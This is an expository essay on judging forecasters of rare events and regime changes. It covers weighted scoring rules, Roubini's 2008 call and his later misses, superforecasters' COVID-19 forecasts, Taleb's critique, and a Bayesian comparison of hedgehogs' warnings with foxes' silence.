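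In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and a random part, and the random part accounts for two-thirds of the variance. Most outcomes lie within 2 of zero. The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part and forecasts it. The "extremist" also knows it but always adds 2.5. Over 10,000 outcomes, the perfect forecaster's mean absolute error is 0.64 and the extremist's is 2.51. But on the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error is smaller, at 1.16 compared with the perfect forecaster's 1.35.

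The ranking reverses because selecting the largest outcomes mostly selects those in which the random part happened to be large. The top 5% of outcomes average about 2.06. On average only a third of that, or 0.69, was predictable, so the perfect forecaster's announcements are about 1.4 too low. The extremist's announcements average 3.19, about 1.1 too high. He comes closer because his constant exaggeration happens to offset luck that nobody could have foreseen.

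Grouping the cases by what the forecaster said avoids the problem. Outcomes average 1 when the perfect forecaster says 1, and they also average 1 when the extremist says 3.5. This grouping matches the listener's position, since he hears the forecast before anyone knows the outcome. He can use evidence about how good forecasts of catastrophe have been, but looking only at what people said before actual catastrophes can mislead him.

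Lerch and colleagues found that the extremist's advantage disappears when enough of the outcome is predictable. When forecasts are scored by squared error and the extremist has an exaggeration of 2.5, the perfect forecaster beats the extremist even on the top 5% of outcomes once chance accounts for less than about 60% of the variance.

### Giving extremes more weight

Someone who cares mainly about disasters might accept all this and still want a score that gives disasters more weight. Multiplying the penalty whenever a disaster happens would do that, but it would also reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *p*, and the Brier penalty counts *k* times as much if the event happens. She minimises her expected penalty by announcing *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*). If she believes 10% and *k* is nine, she should announce 50%. If the score covers only disasters that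 happened, she should announce 100% every time.

*Weighted scoring rules* avoid this by putting the extra weight on questions instead of outcomes. A forecast of inflation, for example, contains answers to a whole series of questions: will it exceed 3%, will it exceed 4%, and so on up to 10% and beyond. The score gives each answer a Brier penalty and counts the penalties for the high thresholds more heavily. In symbols, it is

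∫ *w*(*z*) (*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*,

where *F*(*z*) is the stated probability that the outcome will be at most *z*, the term 1{*y* ≤ *z*} equals 1 if the actual outcome *y* was at most *z* and 0 if not, and *w*(*z*) is the weight on that threshold. The question about 10% inflation counts in quiet years as well as in disastrous ones, so a person who keeps predicting 10% pays for each false alarm.

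Lerch and colleagues applied this score to probability forecasts in the same simulation. Lower scores are better. The "base rate" forecaster knows how outcomes vary in general but nothing about the individual case.

| Forecaster | All outcomes, equal weights | Largest 5% of outcomes only | All outcomes, weight on high thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Base rate | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
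| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is back in last place on the weighted score in the last column. However, the scores of the perfect forecaster and the one who only knows the base rate barely differ, so it would take a great many cases to detect real skill at predicting extremes.

With too few cases, the weighted score can even rank the worse forecaster higher. In another simulation, large outcomes were more common than one of the two competing forecasts implied, and each comparison had only 100 observations. As Lerch and colleagues raised the threshold, the weighted scores increasingly favoured the forecast that underrated large outcomes over the better one. If nothing in the data passes the threshold, the best score goes to whoever gave such an outcome the lowest probability. This is a problem for judging forecasts of regime changes, because a record may contain one or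 none. A weighted score can show that someone warns of recessions too often, but if someone warns of a kind of event that has never happened, the score will favour the people who dismissed it.

### The prophets of 2008

After the financial crisis of 2008, journalists looked for people who had predicted it. The most famous was Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University. In 2005 he had said that speculation in house prices would soon sink the economy. CNNMoney (2008) wrote that people had called him a Cassandra at the time but now considered him a sage. Loungani (2009), in *Seeing Crises Clearly*, a profile for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, noted that he was the only professor on a list of the fifty most influential people in finance.

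His other forecasts from those years were much less successful. Econlib (2011) quotes a list compiled by the journalist Joe Keohane:

- In October 2008 Roubini said that the government would have to close the markets for a week or two. It didn't.
- In January 2009 he said that oil would stay below $40 a barrel all year. It ended the year just under $80.
- In March 2009 he said that the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600 that year. It finished above 1,115.

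Roubini's famous call also came too early. According to Crossing Wall Street's *Nouriel Roubini in TNR*, he told Reuters in September 2005, just after Hurricane Katrina, that economic disaster was imminent, but the recession was still more than two years away. The economist Nariman Behravesh, quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *The Prime of Mr. Nouriel Roubini*, said that Roubini had been gloomy for ten years and "eventually something was going to be right".

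Behravesh's explanation works better for predictions of fairly common events than for predictions of rare ones. If a recession has a 15% chance of starting in any given year, someone who predicts one every year for ten years has an 80% chance of being right at least once. For a banking collapse with a 2% chance each year, that falls to 18%. Roubini also wasn't always pessimistic. Fortune's *Nouriel Roubini call me Dr. Boom* (2014) reports that he told a hedge fund conference that many of the risks to the world economy had receded. So he may not have been right in 2008 just because he kept repeating the same prediction, though his misses in the following months are a good reason not to rely on his numbers.

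The public rarely sees such misses alongside the hits. Nouriel Roubini's website has a list headed "What Nouriel got right", and people who predicted a crash that never came get no profiles. This is *survivorship bias*, the error of judging a group by its successes because its failures are out of sight. Knowing about this bias may not protect people much. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (2021), participants saw examples of successful companies whose founders had all dropped out of college, or had all graduated, and then bet on a new company. Those who had seen the dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a company founded by a dropout, even though participants acknowledged that the examples were biased.

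In Institutional Investor's *How Nouriel Roubini Became a Research Brand*, Roubini himself said, "The fact that I made a right call a few years ago doesn't matter".

### One idea in one field

Denrell and Fang define ability as average accuracy over a wide range of forecasts. This measure is sensible for choosing a chief economist, but less useful for deciding whether to believe an engineer who says that a particular dam will fail, since her opinions about inflation and elections are irrelevant. Their typical lucky forecaster also makes extreme forecasts, as a hedgehog does, but he raves about every new product instead of relying on a single theory.

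The pattern appeared even in the *Wall Street Journal* panel, where economists were predicting only a handful of quantities in their own speciality. Trading Game's *Do Any Economists Have Superior Forecasting Skills?* searched a large set of Bloomberg survey forecasts for general skill, skill at one variable and skill at particular events, and found very little of any of them, according to its abstract.

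But insight may be unusually hard to find in forecasts of economic indicators. Mitchell and Pearce found that most of the *Journal*'s forecasters couldn't beat a random walk, which in effect predicts that tomorrow's value will be the same as today's. Denrell drew a contrast with the Olympic 100 metres, where nobody wins by a fluke because even qualifying takes real ability. An engineer who has measured the cracks in the dam may depend on luck much less than someone forecasting interest rates. Cameron suspected that some correct calls come from people whose "angle of vision" shows them a detail that others miss. An extreme forecast based on such a detail can be more careful than a moderate one.

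Suppose a third editor has a much better test, which picks out eight of the ten bestsellers and only two of the other 990 manuscripts. When she predicts a bestseller, she is right 80% of the time. The excitable editor also caught eight of the ten, and he is as likely as she is to catch the next one, so we can't tell them apart by their hits alone, however many they accumulate. They differ in their false alarms, since she has two and he has 198.

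This is why repeated correct bold predictions are weaker evidence of good judgement than they seem. Denrell said that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke. If 55 forecasters each make two independent predictions with a one-in-ten chance of coming true, there is about a 42% chance that at least one of them gets both right. Consistent accuracy over a complete record is much better evidence. Slate Star Codex reports that in the forecasting tournament Tetlock's team entered, forecasters' accuracy in one year had a correlation of 0.65 with their accuracy in the next. About 70% of the superforecasters, the people with the best scores, kept that status for a second year.

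Success after early failure can be more informative than ordinary success, but only under certain conditions. Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2022) argue in *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* that it is especially impressive when early failure hurts weak candidates' chances more than strong candidates' chances. This might apply to researchers who kept working on an unpopular method after losing their funding, if the weaker ones were much less likely to recover.

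A person with one idea may never make enough forecasts for a complete record. The best substitute is an explanation of how the predicted event would come about, because other people can then check several steps instead of a single outcome. RealClearMarkets' *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011) defends Roubini on this ground. In a 2006 speech to the International Monetary Fund, he argued that a housing collapse would spread through the financial system. According to the article, this argument would have been illuminating even if he had been wrong about the recession's severity. Before the crash, a listener in 2007 could have checked whether house prices were falling and which banks held the mortgages.

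Checking whether a crisis happened for the reasons a forecaster gave can also count against the forecaster. WBAA (2012), a public radio station, looked back at several people who had foreseen trouble and found that the panic Roubini had expected over US Treasury interest rates never came. It also covered the Marxist economist Richard Wolff and the free-market investor Peter Schiff. Both could cite the crash as proof of their theories, but those theories contradict each other, so at least one of them had been right for the wrong reasons.

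## Why careful forecasting can miss a sudden change

The careful editor who never predicted a bestseller was right to hold back, because test readers' enthusiasm was weak evidence. But careful forecasters can also miss a change when the evidence for it is strong. Foxes tend to start from how often similar things have happened, average several opinions and revise their forecasts in small steps. These habits work best when the future resembles the past.

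### Base rates and similar cases

According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, Tetlock's team taught its tournament forecasters to take the "outside view", which means looking at how often an outcome occurred in comparable cases before considering the details of the present one. *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)*, a guide for amateurs, lists "a conscious status quo bias" among its basic tools. Favoring the status quo is usually good advice, since experts tend to expect too much change.

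Suppose a ruler has been in power for thirty years. Someone who counted only those years would put the chance of his fall in the next year at about 3%. That estimate is reasonable as long as whatever kept him in power is still working, but not if the army has just stopped obeying him. It is hard to notice such a change in time. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, wrote that intelligence analysts had often reported forces capable of causing unrest in Tunisia and Egypt before the revolts of 2011. But those forces had been present for years, even decades, so their presence didn't show when a revolt would come.

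A forecaster also has to choose a set of similar past cases, called a *reference class*. Every case belongs to many such sets, which give different base rates, and this is known as the *reference-class problem*. In late January 2011, Egypt was a decades-old autocracy and also an Arab state where people had just watched Tunisian protesters drive out their president. Many countries fit the first description, and most of them stayed as they were, but only a handful fit the second, with no earlier record from which to calculate a base rate. In a regime change, the most relevant reference class is often the one with the fewest cases.

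The same problem came up with COVID-19. People who expected governments to contain the new virus could point to SARS, a related virus that governments had eliminated from human circulation by 2003. The blog post *A failure of prediction?* objected that SARS was a single success, and that humanity had failed to control almost every other respiratory virus that spreads between people. It is easier to pick the right reference class after the event, but a fox could have considered both beforehand. The gap between them would have been a good reason not to assign a very low probability to containment failing.

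### A growing outbreak inside a stable total

Exponential growth can make a base rate look right until very late. Suppose a disease has infected 75,000 people in one country, where it has stopped spreading, and 1,000 people elsewhere, where cases double every four days. If that continues, the total will be only 107,000 after 20 days but will pass 200,000 by day 28.

A base-rate forecaster finds that health authorities contained nineteen of the last twenty such outbreaks, and puts the chance that they won't contain this one at 5%. A trend forecaster calculates that 28 days allows seven doublings, which would turn 1,000 cases into 128,000 and bring the total to 203,000. A third forecaster assumes that the total will keep rising every four days by as many cases as it did in the previous four, and the last column of the table shows the resulting predictions.

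| Day | Cases elsewhere | Total | Straight-line forecast for day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 76,000 | 79,500 |
| 12 | 8,000 | 83,000 | 99,000 |
| 20 | 32,000 | 107,000 | 139,000 |
| 24 | 64,000 | 139,000 | 171,000 |
| 28 | 128,000 | 203,000 | |

After twelve days the total has risen by only 9%, and the base-rate forecaster has seen little reason to change her mind. The straight-line forecast is still too low four days before the end.

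However, the trend forecaster's answer depends heavily on how fast cases double. If they doubled every five days instead of every four, the total on day 28 would be about 123,500. She is right to look at the growth rate, but she would be wrong to call the outcome certain.

### What superforecasters expected from COVID-19

The real outbreak looked much like this in February 2020, when China's count was levelling off and cases elsewhere were starting to multiply. On 20 February, a group of superforecasters gave a 3% chance that the World Health Organization (WHO) would report more than 200,000 cases one month later. According to the Winton Centre's *New blog*, two weeks later they saw no reason to revise that estimate.

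Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020) reports that on 13 March the superforecasters gave an 86% chance to a total between 100,000 and 200,000 cases, down from a peak of 96% in early March, and a 13% chance to anything higher. The latest count was 125,288, about 7,000 more than the day before. Adding 7,000 a day would have given about 181,000 by 20 March. But 7,000 was a daily rise of 5.9%, and growth at that rate would have given about 198,000, so slightly faster growth would have taken the total past 200,000. Growth was already accelerating, since the previous day's rise had been only about 5,000. Eurasia Group wrote that the total "easily could" pass 200,000. It had passed 200,000 by 19 March, when a public version of the question, Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020), closed.

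The forecast of 13 March is harder to defend than the original 3%. In February the superforecasters had to guess whether other countries would contain the virus. By mid-March they could see that most had not, and they could answer the remaining question largely by arithmetic.

### Small, frequent revisions

The best study of how good forecasters change their minds is *Small steps to accuracy*, by Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020). They analysed 515 people who worked alone in the intelligence agencies' tournament between 2011 and 2015. The tournament had 481 questions, typically open for about three months, and people could revise their forecasts at any time. They measured how often each person revised and how far they moved each time. They measured these habits on a random half of each person's questions and accuracy on the other half, so that luck on particular questions wouldn't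 create a false link between the two.

The average forecaster revised an initial forecast once, by 20 percentage points. Atanasov and colleagues used a version of the Brier score twice as large as the one defined earlier, so a 50% forecast scores 0.5. In their model, an otherwise average forecaster scored 0.33 if they moved 10 points at a time and 0.39 if they moved 31. Forecasters who revised often had a similar advantage over those who revised rarely. Forecasters who were already superforecasters made about five forecasts per question and moved by 11 points on average.

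Small revisions were mainly a sign that the person's first forecast had been good and needed little correction; revising less does not in itself make a forecast better. When the researchers recalculated the final forecasts with every revision 30% smaller, the scores got about 4% worse. Making the revisions 20–30% larger improved the scores very slightly, and 65% of the forecasters would have done better with larger revisions. So even in the tournament, people on average reacted slightly too little to news.

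Small steps work when the first forecast is roughly right, but in a regime change it is likely to be badly wrong. The tournament offers only a limited test of this. The status quo held in 77% of the questions the researchers could classify. They compared the questions where time was running out on a change that never came with all the others, including those where a change did happen. On the others, the advantage of small steps was about a third as large and could have been due to chance, although far fewer people had answered enough of these questions. Atanasov and colleagues still thought regime changes were unlikely to reverse their result, since the tournament had covered the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis. They may be right, but their data leave it uncertain whether small steps have an advantage when a sudden change happens.

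Even a fairly large revision can be too small in a crisis. In early February 2020, superforecasters gave a 78% chance that the euro area's output would not shrink in any quarter from July 2019 to the end of 2020. By 6 March they had cut this to 51%, as Eurasia Group reported, and their other answers implied about a 12% chance that output would shrink in two or more quarters. It then shrank in both of the first two quarters of 2020.

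### Averaging, and the recessions economists missed

Averaging forecasts cancels errors in opposite directions, as it did for Tetlock's hedgehogs. It can't remove an error that everyone shares, and people who learned from the same past are likely to share one when the future stops resembling it. Averaging also hides dissenters. If nine economists expect growth of 3% and the tenth expects output to fall by 3%, the average forecast is 2.4% growth.

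Tetlock's tournament team went further and pushed its average forecasts towards 0% or 100%. This makes sense when forecasters hold different pieces of evidence, because the group then has reason to be more confident than any one member. But it also weakens a warning that already has a low probability. Squaring the odds, for example, turns an average forecast of 10% into about 1%.

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, tested the "consensus" forecast, which is the average of private economists' growth forecasts, for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They counted any year in which output fell as a recession, which gave 153 recessions and 1,153 other years.

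| Date of the forecast | Recessions foreseen, out of 153 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 |

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did about as badly as the private economists. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported that, across a wider set of countries, the IMF was projecting fewer than a quarter of downturns by the spring of the year they occurred.

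The figure of five out of 153 exaggerates the failure, because the consensus is a single growth figure and can't show the risk of a recession. An economist who sees an 80% chance of 3% growth and a 20% chance of a 3% fall will forecast 1.8% growth. Economies are in recession only 12% of the time, so she has noticed an unusually high risk, but the study counts her forecast as a miss if a recession follows. This excuse is weaker for forecasts made in April of the recession year itself, when the consensus still missed 69 of the 153 recessions.

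By October of the year before, the economists had lowered their forecasts in 134 of the 153 cases, but not by enough. Looking only at recession years makes even the best possible forecaster seem too slow. But An and colleagues found that economists also revised their forecasts slowly in ordinary years, which that selection can't explain. Averaging may be part of the cause. If ten economists each react fully to bad news when they update, but only two of them update each month, the average takes five months to absorb it.

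The study shows that a listener who relies on the consensus will rarely get a year's warning of a downturn. It provides little evidence about which individuals to trust, because nobody sorted these economists into foxes and hedgehogs, and most recessions are not regime changes.

### When a low probability comes true

A forecaster who gives 5% to an event that happens has not necessarily made a mistake, since one in twenty of a calibrated forecaster's 5% forecasts should come true. The superforecasters gave Brexit a 23% chance shortly before the referendum. Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020) defends them, arguing that they were close to the best anyone could do with the information available.

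That defence is sound for Brexit, since events with a 23% chance happen often. It is less convincing for the COVID-19 forecasts. One outcome can't refute a 3% forecast, but a critic doesn't need hindsight to fault forecasters for leaving it at 3% for two weeks while the evidence changed.

Forecasters who think like foxes can still predict drastic change, however. The journalist Alyson Krueger reports that on 17 March 2020, when the United States had recorded fewer than 100 Covid-19 deaths, the superforecasters' median forecast for deaths worldwide by the end of March 2021 was about 2.5 million. The official count was 2,818,245. The example comes from the company that sells their forecasts, which had an incentive to choose a successful one. Still, it shows that people who had been slow to expect 200,000 cases could foresee a global catastrophe less than four weeks later.

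They were less successful with Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, giving it less than a 50% chance in early 2022. The company said in its review that decisions under one person's control are especially hard to predict. Hedgehogs face the same difficulty unless their one idea is about that person.

### Taleb, Tetlock and extreme events

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, has a more basic objection, which is that the probability of an event is often the wrong thing to forecast. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) describes a trader who expects the market to rise but bets on a fall. This is consistent if, for example, the market has a 90% chance of rising by 1% and a 10% chance of falling by 20%, because betting on a rise would then usually win but lose money on average.

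The gap between the two is widest for quantities with *fat tails*, where a few enormous cases account for much of the total. Adults taller than two metres average only slightly more than that, but when deaths in a war or epidemic pass a large threshold, the toll can be many times the threshold. If the chance of exceeding a large number *K* shrinks in proportion to *K*^(−α), with α above 1, the average of all the outcomes above *K* is α/(α − 1) times *K*. With α at 1.15, a value Taleb uses for illustration, that is 7.7 times *K*. Someone who correctly predicts more than a million deaths has therefore left out most of what a government needs to know, which is how far above a million the toll could go.

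A yes-or-no format can leave out a lot, as one COVID-19 question shows. Good Judgment Open's *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19) will the World* (2020) asked in February about deaths by 1 June. It closed on 15 March at "More than 5,500", but by 1 June the WHO had counted about 370,000. Adding questions with higher thresholds would help, as in the weighted scores described earlier, but Taleb replies that it would take infinitely many to match an open-ended loss exactly.

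In a later paper, Taleb and his co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, answered that the tournament was never meant to measure extreme risks. Its organisers had chosen questions whose answers experts thought between 10% and 90% likely, because skill would show on those questions. Tetlock and his colleagues conceded that their methods may help less as events become rarer, and said that nobody knew how rare an event had to be before the benefit disappeared. This limits premise 1, because foxes' better average accuracy in the tournament is not direct evidence that they are better at judging a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe.

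Taleb's argument doesn't support trusting hedgehogs, though, because he wants people to limit their exposure to disasters, whoever predicts them. Tetlock and colleagues replied that this still requires probabilities, since nobody can afford to insure against every imaginable disaster. Without some way to dismiss the least likely ones, anyone with a frightening story could block genetically modified crops or a particle collider.

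False alarms are a problem even for good forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues roughly estimate that superforecasters who catch half of the events that happen will raise false alarms in 16% of the cases where the event does not happen, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. If the same skill carried over to an event with a 1% base rate, 1,000 cases would produce five correct warnings and about 158 false ones. Officials who warn of danger already seem to need more restraint. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners, and found them overconfident and especially prone to false positives.

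A forecast can be useful long before the event becomes likely. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent American president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his estimate of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. The best yes-or-no answer is "no" at either figure. But if preparing costs a twentieth of the harm it would prevent, it is worth doing at 10% and not at 1%.

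## How much a hedgehog's warning and a fox's silence are worth

Whether a hedgehog's warning should raise a listener's estimate from 1% to 10% depends on how often hedgehogs warn of changes that never come. Nobody has counted these false alarms for regime changes. An invented example can still test premise 3, that a rule favouring foxes gives too little weight to those who foresee regime changes, and premise 4, that the missed changes outweigh the false alarms avoided.

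### An invented example

Suppose there are 1,000 possible changes, such as the fall of a particular government or the collapse of a particular currency, and 20 of them happen. A typical hedgehog warns of 60% of the changes that happen and 15% of those that don't. For a typical fox, the figures are 20% and 1%.

| | Hedgehog | Fox |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, out of 20 | 12 | 4 |
| False alarms, out of 980 | 147 | 9.8 |
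| Share of warnings that are right | 7.5% | 29% |

A fox's warning is almost four times as likely to be right as a hedgehog's, but hedgehogs predict three times as many of the real changes. If there are as many hedgehogs as foxes, three in four of those who predicted a real change are hedgehogs.

Much of the dispute comes from confusing "most who were right were hedgehogs" with "most hedgehogs who warn are right". In the example, 75% of those who were right were hedgehogs, but only 7.5% of hedgehogs' warnings were right. Defenders of hedgehogs think of the people who foresaw some upheaval, while critics think of all the predicted upheavals that never came. The two sides could therefore agree on every number in the table and still draw opposite conclusions about whom to trust.

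The 75% also depends on the ratio of hedgehogs to foxes. With nine foxes for every hedgehog, only a quarter of the people who called a real change would be hedgehogs, though each hedgehog's warning would be as reliable as before.

The hedgehog's extra hits also don't require better insight. Suppose each adviser warns when the evidence passes some threshold, and the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width whether or not the change is real. If a fox with these rates lowered her threshold until she had as many false alarms as the hedgehog, she would catch about 67% of the real changes, compared with his 60%. She misses more than he does only because she waits for stronger evidence. A listener could therefore get many of the hedgehog's hits by asking the fox for a probability instead of waiting for her to warn.

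### What each warning does to the odds

A hedgehog's warning has a likelihood ratio of 4 (60% divided by 15%), and a fox's warning has a ratio of 20 (20% divided by 1%). The fox says nothing about 80% of the changes that happen and 99% of those that don't, so her silence has a likelihood ratio of about 0.81.

Under Bayes' theorem, each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. Before anyone speaks, the odds of a given change are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A hedgehog's warning raises them to 4 to 49, a probability of 7.5%. If a fox is silent about the same change, the odds fall to about 3.2 to 49, or 6.2%. A listener who ignores hedgehogs and counts only the fox's silence arrives at 1.6%, below the 2% he started with.

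| Hedgehog | Fox | Changes that happen | Changes that don't | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns | Warns | 2.4 | 1.5 | 62% |
| Silent | Warns | 1.6 | 8.3 | 16% |
| Warns | Silent | 9.6 | 145.5 | 6.2% |
| Silent | Silent | 6.4 | 824.7 | 0.8% |

Nearly half of the real changes are in the third row, where the hedgehog warns and the fox doesn't. The fox's silence there is little reason to dismiss the warning, because she is silent about most real changes. She is still the more reliable adviser, because she is usually careful before she warns. It would take seven silent foxes, each judging independently, to cancel out one hedgehog's warning.

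Silence can be even weaker evidence than this. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, give silence its own likelihood ratio, which equals 1 if the person would have been silent either way. Their example is Bertrand Russell's hypothetical teapot, which orbits the Sun and is too small to see. Nobody has evidence against the teapot, but nobody would have any even if it didn't exist. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, likewise concluded that textbook arguments from missing evidence are often weak rather than fallacious.

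People seem to understand this to some extent. Young and colleagues had 325 participants read about politicians who ignored a question about whether a tax reform had worked. Participants inferred more from the silence of a finance minister than from the silence of a junior politician who might not have known the answer. Similarly, the silence of a fox who has never considered a change should leave the listener's estimate at 7.5%. A fox who has studied the hedgehog's reasons and can say where they fail provides much stronger evidence than silence, and might justify lowering the estimate back to 2% or below.

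The results also depend on the invented rates. If the hedgehog raised false alarms about 30% of the changes that don't happen, his warning would have a ratio of 2, and the probability of a change when he warns and the fox is silent would be 3.2%. At 60%, his warning would tell us nothing, because he would warn equally often whether or not a change was coming. Tetlock found that hedgehogs expected too much change, so their true false-alarm rate may be high. The fox's ratio of 20 may also be too high. Tetlock and colleagues roughly estimate that superforecasters catch half of the events and raise false alarms in 16% of the other cases, which gives a ratio of about 3, though someone who warned less readily would normally have a higher one.

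### When advisers share their evidence

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the advisers' warnings are independent among the changes that happen and also among those that don't. This means that, within each group, knowing whether the hedgehog warned doesn't help to predict whether the fox did.

With one hedgehog and one fox, this assumption hardly matters. If the hedgehog catches every real change that the fox catches, and their false alarms never coincide, the probability of a real change when he warns and she is silent is 5.2%. If they never catch the same real change, but all her false alarms coincide with his, it is 8.0%. As long as the four rates stay the same, every other pattern gives a probability within this range.

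The assumption that advisers judge independently matters a great deal when there are many of them. Suppose one hedgehog warns and twenty foxes are silent. If the foxes judged independently, the probability falls to about 0.1%. If all twenty only looked up the same base rate, their silence is no more evidence than one fox's, and the probability is still 6.2%. The same applies to hedgehogs. Two independent warnings raise the probability from 2% to 25%, but if one hedgehog got the idea from the other, it may stay at 7.5%.

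Barnett's *Belief Dependence* illustrates this with people who judge the sex of a chicken. One person uses its head movements and millions of others use its strut, and both methods are right 90% of the time. If the first person says female and the millions say male, the chances are still about even, because the millions all use the same method. Barnett proposes that a second person's opinion adds nothing if a listener could have predicted it with certainty from the first person's.

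Some philosophers think an opinion can be evidence even when it depends on someone else's. Goldman argued that a novice shouldn't simply count experts, but Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind this argument is not true in general. Jennifer Lackey, whom Barnett discusses, points out that a follower may have checked whether the leader is reliable, in which case the follower's agreement is some evidence. A listener can therefore ask what would have made the second adviser disagree. If a fox would have warned had she found a fault in the base rate, her silence is some evidence, even if she started from the same number as everyone else.

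### When an unlikely warning is worth acting on

A listener who gives the change a 6.2% chance still expects it not to happen, but may have good reason to prepare for it. Preparing is worthwhile when it costs less than the probability of the change multiplied by the loss that preparing would prevent. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on weather forecasting, traces this rule to Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977.

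Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each spend an hour helping, and their time is worth $10 an hour, a false alarm costs $60. If a wolf would otherwise kill three sheep worth $200 each, the boy should call for help whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Up to 90% of his calls could then be false alarms even if he did nothing wrong.

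In the example of the 1,000 changes, suppose that preparing for a change costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 10, 30 or 100 units if the change happens. The table shows total preparation costs plus unprevented losses for listeners who follow the rule but hear different advisers.

| Loss prevented | No adviser | Fox only | Hedgehog only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 174 | 200 | 174 |
| 30 | 600 | 494 | 399 | 361 |
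| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 959 | 809 |

When preparing prevents a loss of only 10 units, the hedgehog is no help, because a 6.2% chance is too low to justify preparing. At 30 units, a listener who hears only the hedgehog does better than one who hears only the fox, even though the fox is the better source by the Brier score. A listener who turns warnings into the correct probabilities scores 0.0186 with the fox and 0.0190 with the hedgehog.

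At 100 units, the listener who hears only the fox prepares for all 1,000 changes, since even a 1.6% chance is too high to ignore. Hearing the hedgehog as well helps because his silences show the listener which 831 changes are unlikely enough to leave alone.

So in this example premise 4 is false at low stakes and true at higher ones, which fits Gardner and Tetlock's remark that the trade-off is a value judgement. Only the loss that preparation would prevent counts, so if a war would do 60 units of damage and preparing would halve it, the relevant figure is 30.

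### Twenty hedgehogs

Suppose that twenty hedgehogs, instead of one, each warn of a different change, and the foxes are silent about all of them. Each warning has a 6.2% chance of being right, so on average about one comes true and nineteen are false alarms. If preparing for a change prevents 30 units of loss when that change happens, it is still worth preparing for all twenty, because doing so costs 20 units and saves an expected 37.

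But the costs may not simply add up. A government that can afford only five preparations has to choose among the twenty warnings, and the likelihood ratio doesn't help it choose because it is the same for all of them. Some warnings also conflict. If one hedgehog expects runaway inflation and another expects prices to collapse, preparing for either could make the other worse.

False alarms can also make people stop listening. Roulston and Smith modelled this by assuming that people comply with fewer warnings when more of them are false. The best threshold for issuing a warning then rises above the ratio of cost to loss. In their simplest version, with very cheap precautions, it rises to 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office used for its early warnings of severe weather. They preferred forecasters to publish probabilities and let each listener decide when to act.

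The hedgehogs could instead all consider the same 1,000 changes. If they judge independently, at least one of the twenty will almost certainly have warned of any change that happens, which is why somebody can claim credit after nearly any surprise. But about 942 of the 980 changes that don't happen will also have drawn at least one warning. The fact that *some* hedgehog warned of a change therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.04, which makes it almost worthless as evidence. The listener needs to know how many of the twenty warned. On average, twelve will warn of a change that is coming, compared with three for a change that isn't.

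Actual counts of false alarms are hard to find. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases in which critics said governments had regulated a health or environmental risk that didn't exist. They confirmed only four as false alarms: swine flu in the United States in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and the evidence on another third was still inconclusive.

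Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their evidence supports this for regulation, though they counted an alarm as false only when scientists were at least highly confident that there was no harm. It doesn't show that most warnings are right, because they excluded alarms that regulators never acted on, such as the claim that coffee causes pancreatic cancer. A listener deciding whether to believe a hedgehog needs to count those too. False alarms can also do more than waste money. The response to swine flu, one of the four confirmed cases, caused some deaths.

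### Heuristics that almost always work

If a listener counts only how often advisers are right, the best adviser in the example is someone who never warns of anything. That person is right about 98% of the changes, compared with 97.4% for the fox and 84.5% for the hedgehog. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote an essay about this problem called *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*.

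Alexander's characters include a security guard who assumes every noise is the wind, a doctor who tells every patient that it's nothing, and a futurist who denies that any invention will change the world. Each is right 99.9% of the time, and Alexander says a rock with the answer written on it could replace any of them. They also create false confidence. Someone who knows a disaster has a 0.1% chance may consult several experts, hear "no" from all of them, and lower the estimate to 0.001%, without realising that the experts were all following the same rule of always saying no.

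In another of his stories, a queen asks her volcanologists when the island's volcano will erupt. It has a one in a thousand chance of erupting each year. She punishes honest volcanologists when they worry about the colour of the lava and nothing happens. A cult that always says the volcano won't erupt takes their place, and after five hundred years nobody is left to recognise the signs. The volcano has a 61% chance of staying quiet for five hundred years, so a perfect record over that time would not show skill.

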